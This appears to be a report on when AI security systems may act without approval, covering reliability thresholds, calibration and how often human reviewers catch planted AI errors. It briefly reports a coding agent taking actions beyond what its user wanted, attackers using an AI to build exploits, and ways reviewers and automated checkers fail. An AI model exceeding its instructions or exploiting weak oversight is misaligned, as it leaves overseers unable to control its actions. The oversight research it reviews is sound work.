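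Aids that were 64% and 67% reliable had opposite effects in different tasks. In the flying task, two aids were both 60% reliable, but the one that raised many false alarms did much more harm.

The evidence that poor aids do harm is limited. Only the drone study and the flying study found any negative effects. Both came from the same research group, and in both the aid helped with a task that people did alongside a more important one. Without these two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Most of the 12 studies also used people who weren't experts in the task. Rein and colleagues suspect that experts, who do well without help, could do worse even with an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable.

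The percentage also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. In one set of tests, its best reliability was 96% when correctly ignored pairs of aircraft counted as correct answers, and 19% when they didn't count. The gap can be even larger in security. The detector that raised about 1,000 false alerts a day for 20 real ones is 99.9% reliable by the first method and 2% by the second.

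#### Later tests

Later experiments also found that good aids help, but mostly found weak aids useless rather than harmful. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate, but only when the task was difficult. With a less reliable aid, they did about as well as with none.

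*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows with a mathematical model that a person who trusts a weak aid too much may do worse than they would alone, whereas ignoring the aid does no harm. The model also predicts little gain from pairing a person and an aid whose abilities are very different. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts the reliability threshold at about 75% and warns that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

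People also make poor use of reliable aids. *Ironic efficiency* found that people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid, because it deserved little attention, but fell far short with the more reliable ones. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, reached a similar conclusion.

How reliable an aid must be can depend on its design. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a less reliable aid lowered people's hit rate when its advice was moderately transparent, but made no clear difference when the advice was highly transparent.

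Explanations can also mislead. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to look for faulty bars in pictures from a simulated chocolate factory. People saw an AI's verdict on whether there was a fault, and sometimes a highlight showing where. Correct highlights helped, but when the AI correctly reported a fault and highlighted the wrong place, people looked at the real fault less often and made more mistakes. An accuracy score would still count those verdicts as correct. A security system that correctly reports an intruder but points to the wrong computer could mislead an analyst in the same way.

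#### Why 70% is not a licence to act

In the studies behind the 70% figure, participants could see all the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes. The figure compares a person with an aid to a person without one. When a system acts alone, nobody is there to reject its wrong answers.

Suppose that an AI correctly identified 70% of the real alerts in the hospital's queue and 70% of the false ones. Each day it would flag about 14 real alerts and mistakenly flag about 300 false ones, so p would be about 4%. The reliance threshold for disconnecting a laptop when a reviewer is available is 21%, so the AI shouldn't do even that by itself.

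A team also can't use the figure to decide when to stop checking a very good system. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared faces with help from a system that was 95% accurate. Even those who trusted the system did worse with its help than the system did alone.

### The 2025 autonomy levels

The framework that Mohsin and colleagues proposed for security centres in 2025 comes closer to the question of when a system may act alone. It calculates a system's autonomy, A, from the complexity of the task, C, its risk, R, and the analysts' trust in the system, T, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

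A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R) × (1 − T)

The two λs are weights for complexity and risk. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. The result corresponds to one of five levels:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing, because analysts do all the work |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Rank alerts and recommend actions |
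| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Prepare a response and wait for approval of critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7 to 0.8 | Act on defined tasks while analysts supervise |
| 4 | 0.9 to 1.0 | Run most of the work, with periodic audits |

Mohsin and colleagues chose these numbers rather than measuring them. They adapted the levels from a standard for self-driving cars. They give no values for λ₁ and λ₂ and no method for scoring a task's risk. The ranges also have gaps, so a system with an autonomy of 0.65 or 0.85 has no level.

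The formula can also recommend too much autonomy. Suppose isolating a domain controller has the maximum risk of 1 and a complexity of 0.5, both weights are 0.5, and analysts' trust is 0.9. The autonomy is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.93, which is Level 4, so the system would need hardly any supervision. If trust reached 1, the risk would make no difference. In the cost-based formula, by contrast, the threshold keeps rising with the damage a mistake would do.

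Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in simulated attacks on a port, with four attackers and ten defenders in each exercise. Analysts at first checked everything their AI assistant, CyberAlly, flagged, then gave it more freedom as they came to trust it. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. These results are encouraging for the assistant, but they don't show that 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.5 or 0.9 for letting it act without approval. A centre could still use the levels to describe what it allows a system to do, and set the boundaries based on its own costs.

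### Showing that a system meets its threshold

#### Calibration

A threshold of 75% is useful only if the hospital knows p, the probability that an alert is real. A system may attach a confidence to each verdict, but that confidence is unproven until somebody compares it with what happened. The system is calibrated if 80% of the alerts it rates at 80% are real. To check this, the hospital could investigate 200 alerts rated near 80% and count the real ones. If 160 are real, the ratings are right, but if only 100 are, p is 50%. A system that acted on its ratings would then isolate the domain controller when it shouldn't.

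Good calibration overall can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that half of those 200 alerts concern known malware and half concern logins from abroad. If 95 of the malware alerts and 65 of the login alerts are real, the total is still 160. But 65% is below 75%, so acting on the login alerts would be a mistake. The hospital therefore has to check calibration separately for each kind of alert that leads to a serious action.

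Calibration also isn't enough. A system that gave every alert in the hospital's queue a 2% chance of being real would be well calibrated, but it couldn't tell real alerts from false ones.

#### Cases like those in use

Ratings that are right in a test can be too high in the hospital if real attacks are rarer there. The hospital should therefore test the system on a sample from its own queue, or correct the ratings for the lower attack rate.

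The test also needs to include the kinds of attack that matter most. A test made up mostly of scans, like the one Tsegai and colleagues used, gives little evidence of how a system will handle an intruder who is already inside. A hospital can stage rarer attacks itself, as long as it doesn't assume that attacks are as common in its queue as in the test.

#### Enough trials

Suppose that a system fails in a share f of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

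(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate f is about 3 ÷ n when f is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could plausibly still be 1%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

How much evidence the hospital needs therefore depends on the action. For the three actions above, these are the numbers of correct proposals in a row that would show, with the same 95% confidence, that p exceeds the reliance threshold:

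| Action | Reliance threshold | Correct proposals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | 21% | 2 |
| Disconnect a file server | 72% | 10 |
| Isolate a domain controller | 97.5% | 119 |

Two proposals are enough for the laptop because the hospital would tolerate nearly four wrong disconnections in every five. The hospital may be unable to collect the 119 needed for the domain controller, since that would take about ten years if the system proposed isolating it once a month. To get enough cases sooner, the hospital would have to use simulations or pool its results with other hospitals, but those cases would be less like its own.

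An organization might want a limit of one in 1,000 jobs for serious mistakes, such as an agent attacking a computer outside its scope. An agent that does 20 jobs a week would need almost three years to complete the 3,000 jobs needed to test that limit. That is a strong reason to block such attacks with a gateway instead of waiting for proof that the agent won't attempt them.

The trials also have to be independent, and ten alerts from one intrusion are closer to one trial than to ten. Running the same alert several times is useful for measuring how much the verdict varies, because generative AI may give different outputs for identical inputs. But 100 alerts run 30 times each are still only 100 different alerts, and the system might fail on every run of the next one.

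#### Opponents and updates

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that future cases will resemble the trials, but an intruder has good reason to make sure they don't. Suppose a system misjudges one in 1,000 ways of disguising an attack. An intruder who can test disguises on another copy of the system has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 1,000 random attempts, and can then use it every time. The hospital's 3,000 clean trials would accurately measure the system's reliability against ordinary attacks but would be almost irrelevant to this one. The hospital could hire testers to search for such disguises, but their failure to find one wouldn't show that none exists.

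An update weakens the evidence in a different way, because the trials tested the old model. A change to the system's instructions or tools can have the same effect. The hospital could keep a few thousand past alerts with known answers and run them through the system after each change, before letting the new version act alone. It would have to add new alerts regularly and hide some of them from the vendor, so that the vendor could not tune the system to the test.

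GAO found that evaluation criteria are not yet widely accepted, so two vendors who both advertise 99% may have used different alerts, base rates and definitions of an error. Until there is a common standard, a hospital that wants a system to act alone has to write its own criteria into the contract. These should include the threshold for each action, the alerts and number of trials in the test, and the changes after which the system must ask for approval again.

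## What a human reviewer adds

Whether a person should check a system's actions depends on how many of the wrong ones that person would stop. The thresholds for the laptop, the file server and the domain controller were based on a reviewer stopping 90% of them. In two recent tests with planted wrong verdicts or dangerous commands, reviewers stopped about half of the planted errors in one test and 14% in the other.

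### The argument for review

People who want a person to approve each action usually rely on something like this:

1. The reviewer has time to examine the proposal.
2. The reviewer has information that the system lacks.
3. The reviewer can recognise the system's mistakes.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse.
5. Therefore, the reviewer will stop most wrong actions.

A wrong action can get through if any one of these four conditions fails. If each held for 90% of wrong proposals, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop about 66% of them (0.9⁴). This is only a rough illustration, since reviewers don't need inside information to see that some actions are wrong, such as a command to delete every patient record.

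### Time and effort

The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved exploits in 2 to 10 minutes, which was long enough to decide whether to attack but not to check the AI's work. Hurry may make mistakes worse without making them more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one 29 times because of the advice, so the advice did about as much harm as good. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often, but their estimates were further from the truth.

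The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens have this problem, because approving takes one click while refusing means investigating the alert and writing down a reason.

### Information the system lacks

The university's analysts knew about the students' tunnels, and the AI didn't. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary has no such advantage.

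Experiments on people and AI suggest that this matters a great deal. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report. Both analyses measured differences in standard deviations:

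| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

AI usually helps people, but on average the combination does worse than whichever of the two is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, when people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

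In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, an AI was 73% accurate both at classifying pictures of birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's answer.

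The AI in the 2024 analysis is out of date. The 2026 analysis is more relevant, but it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so newer models have replaced many of the models it covers. AI agents also did most of the work of selecting papers and extracting results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is a strict test, because the analysts pick the better one after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance and will sometimes choose wrongly.

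In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The researchers warn that this association may have other causes, but it is one more reason for reviewers to gather their own evidence instead of rereading the AI's.

### Recognising mistakes

#### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should make a person doubt it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

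Several other things can produce the same mistake. Suppose that the hospital's AI calls a real attack harmless and four analysts approve the verdict:

- One reads a log that clearly shows the intruder but believes the AI instead. That is automation bias.
- Another doesn't open the log because the AI has been right all month. That is complacency, or too little monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable.
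- Another opens the log at the end of a long shift and misreads it. That is fatigue, and it would have happened without any AI.
- Another knows from careful tests that the AI is wrong about only one such alert in 10,000, and spends the time on riskier ones. That is reasonable trust, even though this alert was the exception.

The four approvals would look identical in the hospital's records, but shorter shifts would help only the tired analyst, and the one who trusted the AI for good reason may not need to change anything.

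#### The aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice and randomized whether it was right. Because no real AI took part, newer models don't make the experiment obsolete, but the experiment can't show how people react to a real model's explanations.

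Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The rates count changes to right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

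*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

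The cadets resisted wrong advice quite well. Their training may be the reason, though the study can't establish that. Their task, identifying aircraft from a guide, was also much simpler than investigating a break-in. They changed their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

#### Security analysts with wrong advice

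Professionals might be less prone to automation bias than the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did their own kind of work, and many of the studies that found it had used online workers with little reason to care about the result.

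The best test in security doesn't fit that pattern. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes a Microsoft trial with 167 professional security analysts, whom it paid partly for accuracy and speed. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving an attacker access or information. Some analysts saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so the trial planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, with plausible explanations. This is how often analysts judged the emails wrongly:

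| AI's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 12% | 18% |
| Safe, correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Safe, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The AI's verdicts greatly reduced false alarms, but analysts missed nearly three times as many attacks when the AI wrongly called them safe. When the AI wrongly called an email malicious, its advice made no clear difference, and analysts were bad at recognising those emails as safe even without AI.

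Microsoft's agent has probably changed since 2025, but the trial still provides some evidence about reviewers because the researchers planted the mistakes. A newer model's real mistakes could be easier to spot or more convincing.

Not all of the missed attacks are evidence of automation bias. Analysts in the trial were told that the agent's "safe" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so 50 of every 1,000 emails with that verdict would be malicious. Based on the results without AI, an analyst would suspect about 42 of those 50, but also about 333 of the 950 safe ones, so only one suspicion in nine would be right. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a safe email, but an analyst would still score better on average by agreeing with the AI unless they had strong evidence of an attack.

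The result for the hospital is much the same whether the cause is bias or good sense. Analysts corrected only 46% of the AI's wrong "malicious" verdicts on emails and rejected 12% of its correct ones, compared with the assumed rates of 90% and 5%. If reviewers did equally badly with the file server, review would reduce the average loss per alert from $14,600 to about $11,600, rather than to $3,340.

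Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it calls safe, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. This would save a lot of time, but analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent wrongly called safe, even after seeing its verdict. Without review, the number of these attacks missed would more than double. A team could instead have analysts judge a sample of the emails the agent calls safe, without showing them the verdict.

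### Freedom to refuse

In all these experiments, participants could reject the advice without annoying a manager or disrupting a hospital's work, so the results may be better than they would be in a real workplace. If a hospital ranks analysts by how many alerts they close in a shift, an analyst who approves everything will look more productive than one who stops to investigate.

Pressure can also come from outside the team. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as analysing incidents, and many feared that relying on them too much would lead to missed attacks. They were still very willing to adopt the models and said that competition left them few alternatives. The interviews record opinions rather than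 error rates, but a reviewer will find it harder to refuse an AI's proposals if the organisation's business depends on the AI.

### What analysts ask for

Analysts can use an AI and still make the decisions themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to a language model. About 31% were about commands, typically what a command does, and 22% were requests to write or improve text. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, says the analysts left "judgement calls to the human expert".

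That fairly describes what the analysts asked, but it may understate the model's influence. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often included signs of suspicious behaviour and a recommendation for what to do next, so the analyst could get a verdict without asking for one.

The analysts also had good reason not to ask GPT-4 for a verdict. It had no access to eSentire's systems, and they weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts to reach one. The queries date from May 2023 to March 2024, and GPT-4 has long been superseded. Today's agents can search the logs themselves and attach a verdict to every alert, which the analyst sees whether or not they want it. CSIRO plans to study two years of queries, which may show whether the analysts' habits changed.

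### Approval rates

People approve nearly all the actions an agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take actions such as running a command. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue".

An approval rate can't show whether people are careless, because it depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the reviewer. Here are three ways to reach 97% in 1,000 requests:

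| | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, perfect reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Good agent, reviewer who refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Poor agent, weak reviewer | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

To tell these apart, a team has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

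The decline could be due to fatigue, or to complacency after a long series of harmless requests. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier than the rest to begin with.

An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, so adding their review to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too.

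The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose, so an engineer who knows the hospital's systems might do much better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers prefer an agent that interrupts them less. Its checker did worse on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of them, and warns that the checker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, though most of the testers didn't review carefully.

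### Loss of skill

A reviewer who is good at the job today may get worse at it. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how this could happen to operators of industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't practise. Yet the operator needs more skill than before, because the system fails in the difficult and unusual cases.

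Bainbridge also noticed that the problem might take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and they rely on skills that their successors will never learn. The same could happen in security centres. The university's centre also trains people, and most of its analysts are students who stay for one or two years. If an AI gathers all the evidence for them, they may learn to read its reports without learning to notice when it has searched the wrong machine.

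Relying on AI could plausibly weaken analysts' skills, but good measurements of this in security work are hard to find. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 analysis can't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time. Interviewees told Thurner they feared relying on AI, and the university's field study measured use and time, not what analysts could still do without AI.

In Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts do more of this kind of work. If so, recent practice mattered more than years in the job, and analysts who stop practising could lose their advantage quite quickly. The trial didn't follow anyone over time, though, so it didn't test whether this happens.

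A hospital could measure this loss of skill by having each analyst investigate a few old alerts with known answers every month, without AI. If their scores fell from year to year, the hospital would know that its reviewers were becoming less useful. The exercise would also give them some of the practice they were missing.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice that they have good reason to follow. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

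Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The figures are probably too high. They count anyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, and describe these as trials in which the AI had contradicted the participant. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. If the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them, many of the supposedly averse cadets had kept a correct answer.

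In Microsoft's trial, analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct "safe" ones. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable given what the analysts knew, but they still have a cost. In the file-server example, real attacks that the reviewer mistakes for false alarms account for $3,240 of the $11,600 average loss.

A hospital can easily make its analysts' reviews worse by warning them about automation bias. If they respond by doubting everything, they will catch more of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its correct proposals. The hospital should therefore count both the mistakes they miss and the correct proposals they reject before deciding that they have improved.

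### Making review count

#### Fewer and weightier requests

Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse 3% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. They evidently give a plan more thought than a single command. That doesn't prove they are better at catching dangerous plans, since users may reject a safe plan that isn't what they want.

The hospital could still follow the example by asking an engineer to approve a whole night's test, with its targets and limits, instead of 200 separate commands. A gateway would then enforce the limits. The fall from 17% to 5% during the testers' sessions is a good reason to try this, although none of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to few or many requests and compared how many errors they caught.

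#### Evidence that can be checked

The university's assistant originally gave analysts its findings as text. Banstola and colleagues later made it take a screenshot of each page it consulted and present the evidence as an analyst would. Analysts then used its output much more. The researchers concluded that adoption depended more on how easily analysts could verify the output than on anything else.

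The increase in use doesn't show that review improved, because the study didn't test whether analysts caught more errors. A screenshot could make a wrong verdict more persuasive. The experiment with 2,784 people is better evidence that easy correction helps, though it did not involve security work.

Showing a reviewer too much can also lead to worse decisions. Anthropic's automated checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In tests, the checker did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. A hospital could try the same with human reviewers by first showing them the command, its target and the relevant log, and showing the AI's argument only if they ask for it.

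It could go further and ask analysts to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delays of this kind reduced overreliance on AI but risked making people rely on it too little. Recording a verdict first also takes longer, so it suits decisions about a domain controller better than decisions about a laptop.

#### Planted errors

Microsoft and Anthropic have both shown that planted errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Neither tested whether planting them regularly keeps reviewers alert. Airports use a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

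The planted proposals have to be harmless if approved, and they should resemble the mistakes the AI makes. The hospital also needs enough of them to measure the analysts' detection rate reliably. If analysts catch 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, which shows that they fall short of the assumed 90%.

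#### Records of what reviewers changed

The university's researchers could compare the assistant's drafts with the analysts' final reports because they had kept both. A hospital should do the same, and also record what the reviewer opened before deciding and what later turned out to be true. Nobody in these studies tested whether keeping such records makes people review more carefully.

The hospital could at least use the records to judge whether each kind of review is worth the analysts' time. Suppose that over six months analysts refuse 40 proposals to disconnect a laptop, and later investigation finds that 35 of those laptops had an intruder on them. The hospital should then consider letting the system disconnect laptops without review, and have the analysts spend their time on decisions where they have information the system lacks.
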